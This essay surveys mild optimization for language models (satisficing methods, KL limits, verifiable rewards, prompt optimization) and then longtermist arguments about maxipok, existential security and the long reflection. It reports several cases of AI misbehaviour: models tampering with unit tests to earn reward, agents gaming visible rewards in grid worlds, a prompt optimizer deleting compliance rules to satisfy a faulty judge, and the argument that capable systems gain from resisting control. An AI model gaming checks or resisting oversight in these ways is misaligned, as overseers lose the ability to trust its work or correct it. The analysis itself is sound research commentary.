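*SITAlign*, a method that borrows directly from Herbert Simon, is described in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025). It maximizes one goal and requires only that the others reach a threshold. With helpfulness as the main goal and harmlessness as the other, the system chooses each next word or word fragment to maximize

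expected helpfulness − β × KL(π‖*D*), subject to expected harmlessness ≥ threshold.

To solve this, the algorithm multiplies the harmlessness score by a weight λ and adds the result to the helpfulness score. If the system would meet the threshold anyway, λ is zero and harmlessness has no influence. Otherwise, λ rises until the system meets the threshold, at least approximately, since the exact calculation would take too long while the model is writing.

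The researchers chose the threshold by experiment. Their harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. They then compared *SITAlign* with MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers were at least as good as a baseline model's. *SITAlign* did 22.3% better than MOD on helpfulness. It met the researchers' harmlessness requirement, which was to do at least as well as the baseline half the time, but MOD scored higher on harmlessness. The gain in helpfulness therefore came partly from requiring less harmlessness. Raising the threshold further made answers less helpful and soon stopped improving harmlessness, which supports the idea that there is little to gain beyond some level.

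A threshold on the average score gives weak protection, because an average of −12 can come from nine answers in ten scoring about −9.3 and the tenth scoring −36, the worst possible score. Even a rule that every answer must score at least −12 might let through a harmful answer up to one time in ten, as judged by GPT-4. *SITAlign* also satisfices only on harmlessness. It still maximizes helpfulness, subject to the KL penalty, so it can exploit errors in the helpfulness score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces this kind of overoptimization.

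### Training against a checker

Developers now use "verifiable rewards" to train models on mathematics and programming. A program, such as a set of unit tests, marks each answer as passing or failing. This avoids the errors of a learned reward model but checks only the result.

If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the KL-penalized solution multiplies the base model's probability of every passing answer by the same factor. As β approaches zero, the solution becomes the base model restricted to answers that pass. Each passing answer then becomes ten times as likely if 10% of the base model's answers pass, just as under a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, and a million times as likely if only one in a million passes.

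Without a penalty, code that tampers with the tests earns the same reward as code that solves the problem, and training may settle on whichever it happens to find and reinforce. Armstrong's satisficer was likewise indifferent among acceptable plans. In theory, even a very small penalty is worth keeping because it favors the more ordinary solution. The argument for dropping it is that it holds a model near its starting point, and a model has to move far from there to solve problems it used to fail.

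Developers still use limits of this kind when they train large models. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes training in several stages, each with its own objective and terms that keep the model close to the previous stage. But the base distribution changes with each stage, so increases in an action's probability can compound. Three stages that each make an action ten times as likely can together make it a thousand times as likely, and best-of-10 sampling on the finished model can multiply that by ten.

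Adding randomness to training does not replace a good objective. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds. The agent saw one reward, while the researchers recorded a hidden one that reflected what they wanted. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden one and sometimes lowered it. The models were competent enough to quickly find a strategy that earned visible reward, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one. Encouraging more varied actions or prompting the models to explore did not solve this.

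### Optimizing the instructions

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a program rewrite its instructions until a judge, usually another language model, gives higher scores. Wahi reports that one such rewrite raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions simply used the vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

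*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a system correctly flagged missing tax clauses but a faulty label marked this as a mistake. The optimizing program then deleted the tax compliance rules from the instructions, so the system agreed more with the judge but did its task worse. In an ordinary test, a single wrong label would have done little damage because the test would not have changed the instructions.

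Limiting how many words of the instructions the program may change doesn't limit the change in behavior, because one line can alter everything a model does. But a person can read the new instructions and restore the old ones, which is much harder with a change to billions of numerical weights. Wahi also points out that distance from the base model is a poor guide to danger by itself, because a large change may stay where the scores are accurate, while a small one may exploit a scoring error close to ordinary behavior.

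### What models do when they could stop

The AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview heavily for its own coding and offered it only to certain customers. In a risk assessment of the model, Anthropic wrote that it had observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks, but did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals.

This differs from the pink-car problem, in which the system keeps going after it has succeeded. A model that misbehaves to complete a task hasn't finished it. A satisficer that hadn't finished the task wouldn't have reached its threshold either, so it might misbehave too. A rule that treats giving up as an acceptable result, like the refusal that Hegelich and colleagues added to Selten's theory, would help.

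Some tests do measure whether models go beyond what a task requires. In *SimulCost*, where models tune physics simulations and are penalized for each attempt, they often chose much finer settings than the required accuracy called for. They were less efficient on tasks with looser requirements, so they did not reduce their work in proportion to the lower threshold. Habit may explain part of this, since a model with strong defaults can overshoot a requirement without having a goal of exceeding it. For one numerical setting, the right value was 1.0 in 87% of the questions, but Llama-3-70B chose 1.5 every time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it in 87% of cases.

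The runaway behavior that Pihlakas and Kuriakose found is harder to explain by a loose instruction, because their tests penalized excess heavily. A model earned one point for each unit it consumed. If its stock was more than 10 units from the target, it lost ten points per step for each unit of difference. In the run that ended 10,978 units too high, the model lost about 110,000 points on the last step alone. The models saw the rewards for each goal separately, along with the full history, and their failures often began long before that history filled the context window.

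Two other tasks had no fixed target. In one, the model harvested a resource that grew back. Leaving about 14 units in place allowed a harvest of more than 5 at every step, whereas taking everything left only 1 unit for the next step. In the other, the model divided its effort between two stocks with diminishing returns, and balancing the two earned the most. Across the tasks, the models tended to concentrate on one goal and neglect the other. Forethought proposes giving AI systems a utility function that flattens out. Describing diminishing returns in the feedback was not enough to make these models act on them, so a developer following the proposal would have to train the preference into the model and test that it lasts.

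Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that such failures resemble the behavior of runaway optimizers and are not just confusion. They do resemble it, but a competent maximizer would not have kept losing points. In Çağatan and Zhao's simulated boat race, GPT-5-mini similarly began stepping back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward, and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it was oscillating. It averaged 9.4 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps as intended and earned 24.1, so the loop was a poor strategy even for collecting points.

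The prompts in that experiment didn't state the goal, which might explain the behavior. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. The Thinking version reached 48.4 without being told. Good scores could also be misleading. In a test of whether an agent accepts being switched off, the Thinking version did very well because it mistook the switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

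These results come from small or older models and artificial tasks. They still matter for design, because neither a KL penalty nor a small N prevents a model from repeating itself until it has gone far past its target. An ordinary program that monitors the quantity and halts the run when it leaves the permitted range would prevent this.

### The call for a general limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers need a "principled limit" on how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI. Its argument has four steps.

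1. Training never fully achieves its stated objective. No model can represent every possible behavior, the data are finite, and training ends before it reaches the best solution.
2. The stated objective differs from what the developers want, because nobody can write down human preferences completely.
3. Under strong optimization, such a gap can make the true outcome worse. Whether it does depends on how common very large errors are, which developers can't measure without a formula for the true goal.
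4. Systems that become more capable and autonomous gain from staying in operation and resisting control, so the expected failure is an irreversible loss of control.

Since nobody can tell in advance at what point optimization would become harmful or control would fail, the paper concludes that developers must stop short of both. It suggests ending training early to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity so that it can't optimize beyond a certain level.

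The argument depends mostly on the third step. The paper calls the harmful case a "plausible default" because errors can grow in any direction that the objective fails to cover. This is a reason for concern but not a measurement. In the best-of-N experiments, results ranged from a modest decline on school mathematics to near-total failure on BigBench-Hard. The experiments also show that developers can locate the turning point when they can check true quality. The claim that nobody can find it is much stronger for rare or irreversible harm, which is the paper's main concern.

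The remedy is in tension with the first step, because ending training early and restricting capacity both increase the errors described there. The two are consistent if a poorly optimized bad objective is safer than a well-optimized one, but then the danger comes from the objective, and imperfect training partly protects against it.

The paper doesn't specify a level for the limit or a unit for measuring it. It is hard to calculate a safety margin before a point that nobody can locate. It is also unclear which kinds of optimization would count toward the limit. A developer could end training early and then generate a thousand answers to each question and pick the best, or have a program rewrite the model's instructions every night. A limit on training alone would allow both.

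Optimization could be measured by the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities of any output. The factors from training and selection multiply, so a developer could set a limit on their product. If the base model's expected harm is known to be small, the developer can derive that limit from how much harm is tolerable. But a tight limit would also rule out many of the abilities that training is meant to add, because the base model almost never shows them.

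## Aiming for an acceptable future

Developers who limit how hard a model optimizes give up some performance to make disaster less likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has recommended similar priorities for humanity. In his view, people who want a good long-term future should first make sure that nothing ruins it, and care much less about how soon it arrives.

### Why safety outweighs speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilization could use to support people with good lives, so each year before humanity spreads into space means fewer such lives. Bostrom estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

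- The supercluster has about 10^13 stars, and each could power about 10^42 computer operations per second.
- Simulating one human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second.
- The supercluster could therefore support 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once. If each life lasts about a century, a century of delay costs 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 per second.

Even if all these people were biological, with ten billion living around each star, the loss would exceed ten trillion potential lives per second. Speeding up technology therefore seems more valuable than almost anything else.

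Bostrom concludes the opposite, because a delay costs a small part of the future and a catastrophe can cost all of it. Suppose a space-faring civilization would produce value at a steady rate until a billion years from now, and humanity has an 80% chance of founding one. Raising that chance to 81% is worth a delay of *d* years if

0.81 × (1 billion − *d*) = 0.80 × 1 billion,

which makes *d* about 12 million years. Bostrom's own figure is that one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. No policy is likely to delay space settlement by anything like that long, so nearly any effect on the risk matters more than the effect on timing.

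In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates a smaller loss from delay. Each year, the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, which removes only about one part in five billion of what humanity could achieve. By that measure, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of permanent failure by more than about one in five billion.

The argument requires that value adds up across people, at least to a large extent, and that good things matter roughly as much when they happen later. It also requires counting people who will exist only if humanity survives. It doesn't require utilitarianism, and Bostrom allows that friendship, noble character or beauty may matter as well as happiness.

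### Maxipok

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential or drastically and permanently reduces it. Ord includes permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilization never recovers, as well as extinction, so avoiding an existential catastrophe requires more than survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives the example of an AI that takes control of the world and keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

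By 2013 Bostrom had condensed the argument into a rule called maxipok, short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome". An OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers the rule as a rule of thumb for people trying to do good impartially, and it doesn't replace their other duties. Someone following it would choose a project that prevents engineered pandemics over one that makes a safe future arrive sooner or turn out slightly richer.

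Maxipok satisfices over outcomes and maximizes over probability. It treats all outcomes above the threshold the same, but it sets no point at which the probability of reaching the threshold is high enough. The capped goal discussed earlier, having at least one pink car, has the same form.

### Existential security

Ord turns Bostrom's priority into three steps. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It should then spend a long time working out what kind of future to aim for, and only after that try to bring it about.

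To reach security, people have to deal with immediate dangers, which Ord compares to fighting the latest fire. They also have to build institutions and habits that prevent later dangers from becoming serious threats.

A low risk can still be too high if it never falls. At 1% per century, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 centuries. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90.5%. Ord thinks such a decline is feasible because some work, such as building institutions to manage risk, protects many later centuries as well. *What is existential security*, a summary of Ord's account, points out that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

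Ord recommends a strict "risk budget" for the whole future and warns that trying to reduce risk to zero may be counterproductive. This suggests a threshold for probability, which maxipok lacks, as well as one for outcomes. But Ord also describes existential security as reducing total risk by as many percentage points as possible, which is a maximizing goal.

### The long reflection

Ord calls the next stage the Long Reflection. People would try to agree on which future is best, or at least on what they would conclude after ideal reflection. If they still disagreed, they would look for the best compromise, perhaps one that divides the galaxies among different views.

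Proposals for the length of the long reflection range from centuries to a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces an interview in which the philosopher William MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. He reasons that even thoughtful people have made terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle was committed to ethics but defended slavery, and people today are probably making errors just as bad. At Ord's rate of loss, humanity would lose 0.0002% of its potential over 10,000 years of debate and 0.02% over a million years.

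In *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger doubts that "humanity" would decide the future. Most people alive during the Renaissance took no part in it, and a small group of reflective people might likewise make the decision and dismiss anyone who disagreed as unreflective.

The plan assumes that people can still reach better states from an acceptable one. If people survive with their freedom and judgment intact, they can correct their mistakes later, whereas extinction is final. MacAskill therefore wanted society, once secure, to keep as many options open as possible.

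Lukas Gloor, whose work focuses on preventing suffering, objects that survival often doesn't lead to careful reflection. He argues that if wise and humble people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. The greater danger is that compassionate people lose control before anyone has finished reflecting. If only one surviving future in five reaches the reflective stage, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point raises the chance of reaching it by only a fifth of a point. Gloor accepts that keeping options open makes preventing extinction more valuable, but not overwhelmingly so. Existential security, as Ord defines it, excludes permanent dystopia, so Gloor's objection applies mainly to people who equate it with preventing extinction.

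### Limited AI as a first step

The corresponding plan for AI is to use limited systems for bounded tasks that make the world safer or buy time, and to leave ambitious goals until people understand how to specify them. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such a system a "task-directed AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work). Its users would give it one limited task at a time, which it could complete with limited effort, instead of asking it to make the world as good as possible. One proponent of mild optimization expects to use the first AGI, restricted in this way, to help solve the alignment problem more permanently before building a more powerful system.

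MacAskill wants a similar restriction on AI during the long reflection. The systems would do moral philosophy and offer arguments, and people would make the judgments, though they might gradually hand over more decisions, perhaps over a very long time. MacAskill says it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell a powerful AI to figure out what is right and then do it. A trustworthy AI could shorten the research, and some readers of Ord suspect it would make a *long* reflection unnecessary, but people would still have to decide whether to accept its conclusions before acting on them irreversibly.

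It is hard to find a task that is both modest enough to be safe and important enough to help. Designing a vaccine is a bounded task, but it won't stop a careless company from building a dangerous AI. A system that could stop every such company would give its owner enormous power. Solving alignment is something people have never done, and quantilizers offer little protection on such tasks.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. They call for a global ban to gain time without using AI. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) notes that they still seem to favor building it eventually, after a long delay in which genetically enhanced people could help prepare.

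### How good is OK?

Maxipok depends heavily on where "drastic" loss begins. Suppose a future counts as OK if it has at least half the value of the best achievable one. Plan A gives a 90% chance of a future worth 51% of the best, and plan B gives an 85% chance of the best itself. If all other futures are worth nothing, the expected value is 46% of the best under plan A and 85% under plan B, yet A is the better choice under maxipok. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% would make every future under plan A count as an existential catastrophe, and B would become the better choice.

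Bostrom has acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if their value varies continuously. He defended the sharp division by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilizations would over time "asymptote to the optimal track". On that view, the mediocre society in plan A wouldn't stay mediocre. MacAskill and Assadi call the sharp division Dichotomy and reject it. If it holds, though, few plans resemble plan A, and the exact position of the threshold matters little.

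### Extreme measures

A rule of always choosing the option with the higher probability of safety can justify a large loss of value for a small gain in safety. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. If the value of the future is otherwise 1, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95.

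Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, since a 5% loss isn't drastic. This would be true even if the original risk were one in a million. By expected value, the government is worth having only if it removes more than five percentage points of risk.

A defender of maxipok can reply that an actual world government with such powers might become a permanent tyranny. If the chance of that exceeded 1%, creating the government would be wrong under maxipok. This is a good reason to distrust extreme measures in practice, but it doesn't defend maxipok in the example as described, where the loss is certain and moderate. Ord's warning against pursuing zero risk is also a reason against the world government, but the warning limits maxipok and doesn't follow from it.

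The long reflection may need a powerful government too. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that ordinary choices by many people constantly add up to changes that nobody can reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a few catastrophes. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a critic replies that the dispute is really about values, because Hanson doesn't especially want the future to conform to present human values. That may explain why Hanson sees less to gain from the reflection, but it doesn't show how society could keep its options open without intrusive control. A milder version would postpone only a few decisions, such as who may settle other star systems, and let the rest of society change.

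### The cost for people now alive

The case for patience is much weaker if existing people matter most. About 170,000 people die every day, and an advanced AI might have found cures that would have saved many of them. In 2003 Bostrom accepted that someone with this "person-affecting" view would have to balance safety against speed. The 2026 paper works out that balance for superintelligence.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In the simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

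(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% qualifies. Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable, because this model leaves out risk aversion, differences between people and the option of waiting. The result also depends on a huge gain in lifespan. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die at the usual rate. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date gives the following waits, in years.

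| Risk of failure now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and usually pointless if it is very slow. Valuing later years less tends to lengthen the wait, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. Giving priority to the worst off shortens it, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

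Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have an AGI they can study and use. Progress might be very rapid for the first weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year after that, and then slower. A short pause at that point would therefore improve safety more than an equally long pause earlier. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to pause before using it fully. If researchers can test the system, they should base the length of the pause on the results instead of fixing a date beforehand.

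Under maxipok, the same formula implies a much longer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If only the lives of existing people count, the best plan is to wait about nine years and launch when the risk is about 19%. If the only loss from waiting is Ord's one part in five billion per year, the best plan is to wait about 184 years, until the risk is about two in a billion, assuming progress continues for that long.

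Other dangers shorten this wait. If they create a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and a successful superintelligence would end that risk, then waiting about 38 years, until the risk from launching is just under 1%, gives the best chance of survival. Binder (2021) studied the same trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

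In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later work and wrote that the results don't support any particular policy by themselves. A critic expected people to quote the results in favor of acceleration anyway, and thought the life-year calculation had almost no relevance to policy. Bostrom answered that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible moral view, so it is worth knowing what that concern implies. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

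Someone who gives weight to both existing people and future generations can somewhat reduce the conflict between them. Better medicine would lower the risk of dying while waiting. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

A badly designed pause could also make the future less safe. Bostrom lists several ways, such as research moving to secret military programs, or computing power accumulating during the pause and causing a sudden leap when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and enforcing it might require a totalitarian state. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, complained that maxipok is little help when nobody knows whether slowing AI or pressing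 on would lower the risk.

Ord's advice shows how much depends on that judgment. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord recommended against trying to slow technology, because countries that held back would fall behind and the few people concerned about the long term would waste their efforts and alienate those they hoped to persuade. Ord preferred to improve humanity's wisdom and its institutions for cooperation. According to a summary of a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord now thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because increasingly capable systems would make the danger visible to both.

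## The case for aiming higher than an acceptable future

Someone who follows maxipok treats all futures above its threshold as equally acceptable. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi think this is a serious mistake. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, which the research group Forethought published in January 2026, they argue that acceptable futures may differ enormously in value and that people's decisions this century could determine which one humanity gets.

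### Two ways to raise expected value

An action can make catastrophe less likely, or it can make the future better if no catastrophe happens. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the futures that avoid it, with a catastrophe worth 0. If an action changes *P* from *P*₀ to *P*₁ and *K* from *K*₀ to *K*₁, it changes expected value by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

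MacAskill and Assadi call the first term of the sum the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. In their bioweapons example, the authoritarian world government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, but a follower of maxipok counts only the existential impact.

Maxipok can be restated as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action with nearly the best overall impact also has close to the best existential impact. This would be true if trajectory impact were always tiny, as it would be under Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, nearly all possible futures fall into two clusters, one near zero value and one at some high value, and no action can produce a future outside them. If the differences within each cluster are also small, the only useful thing to do is make the high cluster more likely.

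### Would an acceptable society keep improving?

MacAskill and Assadi understand Bostrom to defend Dichotomy by arguing that a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%, much as a planet's gravity pulls in any object that passes close enough.

An immortal dictator who controlled the whole world might learn what is morally best and not care. The dictator might also avoid hearing moral arguments, expecting them to be persuasive and wanting to keep the same aims. Societies without a dictator could also misjudge what is good, ignore it, or find that earlier decisions prevent them from acting on it.

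A better argument for convergence comes from economics. As people get richer, their selfish wants may become satisfied while their wish to do good does not. Suppose a person gets utility of ln(*x*) from spending *x* on themselves and 0.001*y* from spending *y* on doing good. Each unit adds more utility when spent selfishly until *x* reaches 1,000, and after that every further unit goes to doing good. Someone with 2,000 units divides them evenly, and someone with a million spends 99.9% on doing good. If future people are vastly richer than we are, they might spend most of their resources on doing good even if their wish to do so is weak.

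MacAskill and Assadi reply that the desires that can never be fully satisfied may not be moral ones. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Moral desires can also be mistaken. For example, rich believers might fill space with temples to their god. So although the economic argument gives some reason to expect that people will spend most future resources on such desires, it doesn't show that the results are likely to be good.

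### Is a near-best future easy to reach?

Dichotomy could also hold if goodness has a ceiling that most surviving civilizations would approach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with no war, very little suffering and a restored natural world. Intuitively, this is close to ideal, and few people would give it up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

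The ceiling on how good a future can be would have to lie within a particular range. If it is too high, many civilizations will fall well short of it. If it is so low that the present world is already close to it, there is little to gain from protecting the future.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) examines which moral views would make excellent futures common. It assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "near-best" future is worth at least 0.9 and a "mostly-great" one at least 0.5. These values are defined by gambles, so a future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

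| Moral view | What a mostly-great future needs |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Most reachable resources, in nearly the best possible use |
| The value of the whole universe has a ceiling | The same, in practice |
| Humanity's contribution has a ceiling, with goods and bads counted separately | Almost no bads anywhere |
| Humanity's contribution has a ceiling, with bads subtracted from goods first | A modest surplus of good |

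Forethought calls a view "fussy" if mostly-great futures are rare by its standards and "easygoing" if they are common. Only the last of these four views is easygoing.

On the unlimited view, scale alone makes the target narrow. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe does little to weaken the case for aiming higher, because the universe probably contains vast numbers of other beings. Suppose a total welfare of *x* is worth *x*/(*x* + 1). In an otherwise empty universe, a humanity that adds 2 units does only a third more good than one that adds 1. If others already contribute 1,000 units, adding 2 does almost exactly twice as much good as adding 1, just as it would with no ceiling. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney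 and Thomas 2024) shows that, with a large enough background population that our choices don't affect, a wide range of theories that don't simply add up welfare have much the same implications as some theory that does.

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Suppose goods and bads are capped separately, at 1 and −1, and a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the ceiling, while an equal amount of misery gets halfway to the floor. A civilization that filled all 10^22 reachable star systems, with misery in only one of them, would then be worth at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, no more than the one-star utopia. Subtracting bads from goods before applying the limits avoids this, but then a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by goods elsewhere, would count as mostly great if it also contained one more utopia around a single star.

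MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that there is a limit to how bad a future can be. They imagine a solar system full of beings in agony and a technology that would either make this future ten times larger or end it painlessly. If ten times larger is ten times worse, using the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper reverses this condition by requiring a chance below 10%.) If value has a low ceiling but no floor, survival itself looks bad, which hardly supports maxipok. For example, if one star system is enough to come close to the ceiling, a chance of more than about one in 10^22 that civilization fills every reachable star system with suffering would outweigh the value of utopia.

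The choice between these views can reverse a decision. Forethought compares a safe plan with an ambitious one.

| Outcome | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Eutopia, a near-best future | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% |

In this example, eutopia is worth 1 and dystopia is the worst feasible future. If value has no upper or lower limit, common-sense utopia might be worth 0.0001 and dystopia −1, so the safe plan is worth 0.05 and the ambitious plan 0.6. If value has both a ceiling and a floor, common-sense utopia might be worth 0.8, which raises the safe plan to 0.77 and leaves the ambitious plan at 0.6. If value has a ceiling but no floor, dystopia might be worth −10,000, which makes the ambitious plan far worse than extinction.

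Someone unsure which view of value is right needs a common scale to compare them, and the choice of scale matters as much as the views do. If the scale makes the difference in value between extinction and the best future the same on every view, the safe plan is much better. If it instead makes the spread of value across outcomes the same, the safe plan is only slightly better. Comparing the views in pairs favors the ambitious plan. Forethought argues that the more plausible scales give more weight, in choices among good futures, to views on which value has no upper limit, but it draws no strong conclusion.

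MacAskill has since proposed a view in which total value has an upper limit. According to Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), an experience adds less value if many similar ones already exist. In a simplified version with nine kinds of experience, endless copies of one kind are worth at most 6, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full version, each kind of experience contributes to only a tiny part of the whole range, so a future of copies falls much further short of the limit. The limit doesn't make a near-best future easy to reach, because approaching it takes enormous variety.

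### If only the best uses of resources count

Dichotomy might be true for almost the opposite reason. The best way to use matter and energy may produce so much more value than any other likely use that a future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this best use "valorium". For a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, it might be whatever computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. To make the claim testable, they ask whether other likely uses with positive value average less than a thousandth of the best uses' value.

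The case depends on how future people are likely to use their resources, and showing that most *possible* uses are worthless doesn't settle that. Car factories reliably make cars, even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

The evidence on whether the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones is thin and mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may too.

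MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Anyone who prefers the ten years implicitly rates the best possible experience at less than about 1,200 times their own best. MacAskill and Assadi find the ten years at least as attractive, but they remain agnostic because people may be unable to imagine what they would be missing. Human brains did not evolve for happiness, so other minds might have much better experiences.

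### Divided resources and uncertain theories

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. If one group controls 30% of the resources and turns them all into valorium, while the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best. Depending on that group's share, the value could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A small increase in the share held by people with better values would therefore make the future slightly better, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

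This is the most persuasive of MacAskill and Assadi's arguments, because it holds even if they are wrong about valorium, or if most societies would improve over time but a few would not. It is weaker if value has a low ceiling, because one good group might then be enough to get close to that ceiling, provided the other groups don't produce much that is bad.

One critic argued that a very fine division would support Dichotomy by making surviving futures nearly alike. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can move the clusters, and a fine division doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a million groups each independently have a 10% chance of using their resources well. The share that goes to good uses will almost always be within a tenth of a percentage point of 10%. But if better education or institutions raised each group's chance to 11%, the whole cluster would move to 11%.

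The other general argument is based on uncertainty. Suppose someone gives Dichotomy a 50% chance of being true and otherwise considers all values of the future between 0 and 1 equally likely. They should then assign a 30% chance to a value between 0.2 and 0.8, which is too high to be consistent with Dichotomy.

Dichotomy could still dominate the decision if much more were at stake when it is true. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If the best uses might be 1,000 times better than others, they might also be 100,000 times better, or 10 million. Unless each hundredfold increase is at least 100 times less likely than the one before, the most extreme possibilities always matter most, and expected value has no finite limit.

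### Do smaller changes last?

Maxipok might be right even without Dichotomy if the effects of everything except catastrophe eventually fade. On this view, even world wars and dictatorships make no difference to the distant future.

MacAskill and Assadi first point out that this would support preventing extinction, but not preventing existential catastrophe in general. An AI that killed everyone could leave behind a civilization of machines. Because that civilization began with humans, human-originating civilization would have survived by this standard, and preventing an AI takeover would no longer be a priority.

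They also think that permanent changes this century are at least as likely as extinction. An artificial general intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly, store backups and check each copy against the original. Space settlement could have equally lasting effects, because the distances between stars may make a settled system so easy to defend that the first division of space becomes permanent. Shorter-lived events could matter by influencing these permanent changes. For example, a dictator might hold power just long enough to acquire an AI that can preserve the regime.

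A lasting effect is useful to planners only if they can predict whether it will be good. One critic gave the example of a space treaty that countries sign now, which might prevent them from adopting a better one written later with the help of superintelligent AI. MacAskill and Assadi partly avoid this problem by favoring arrangements that expire or need renewal.

### Survival at 80%, value at 10%

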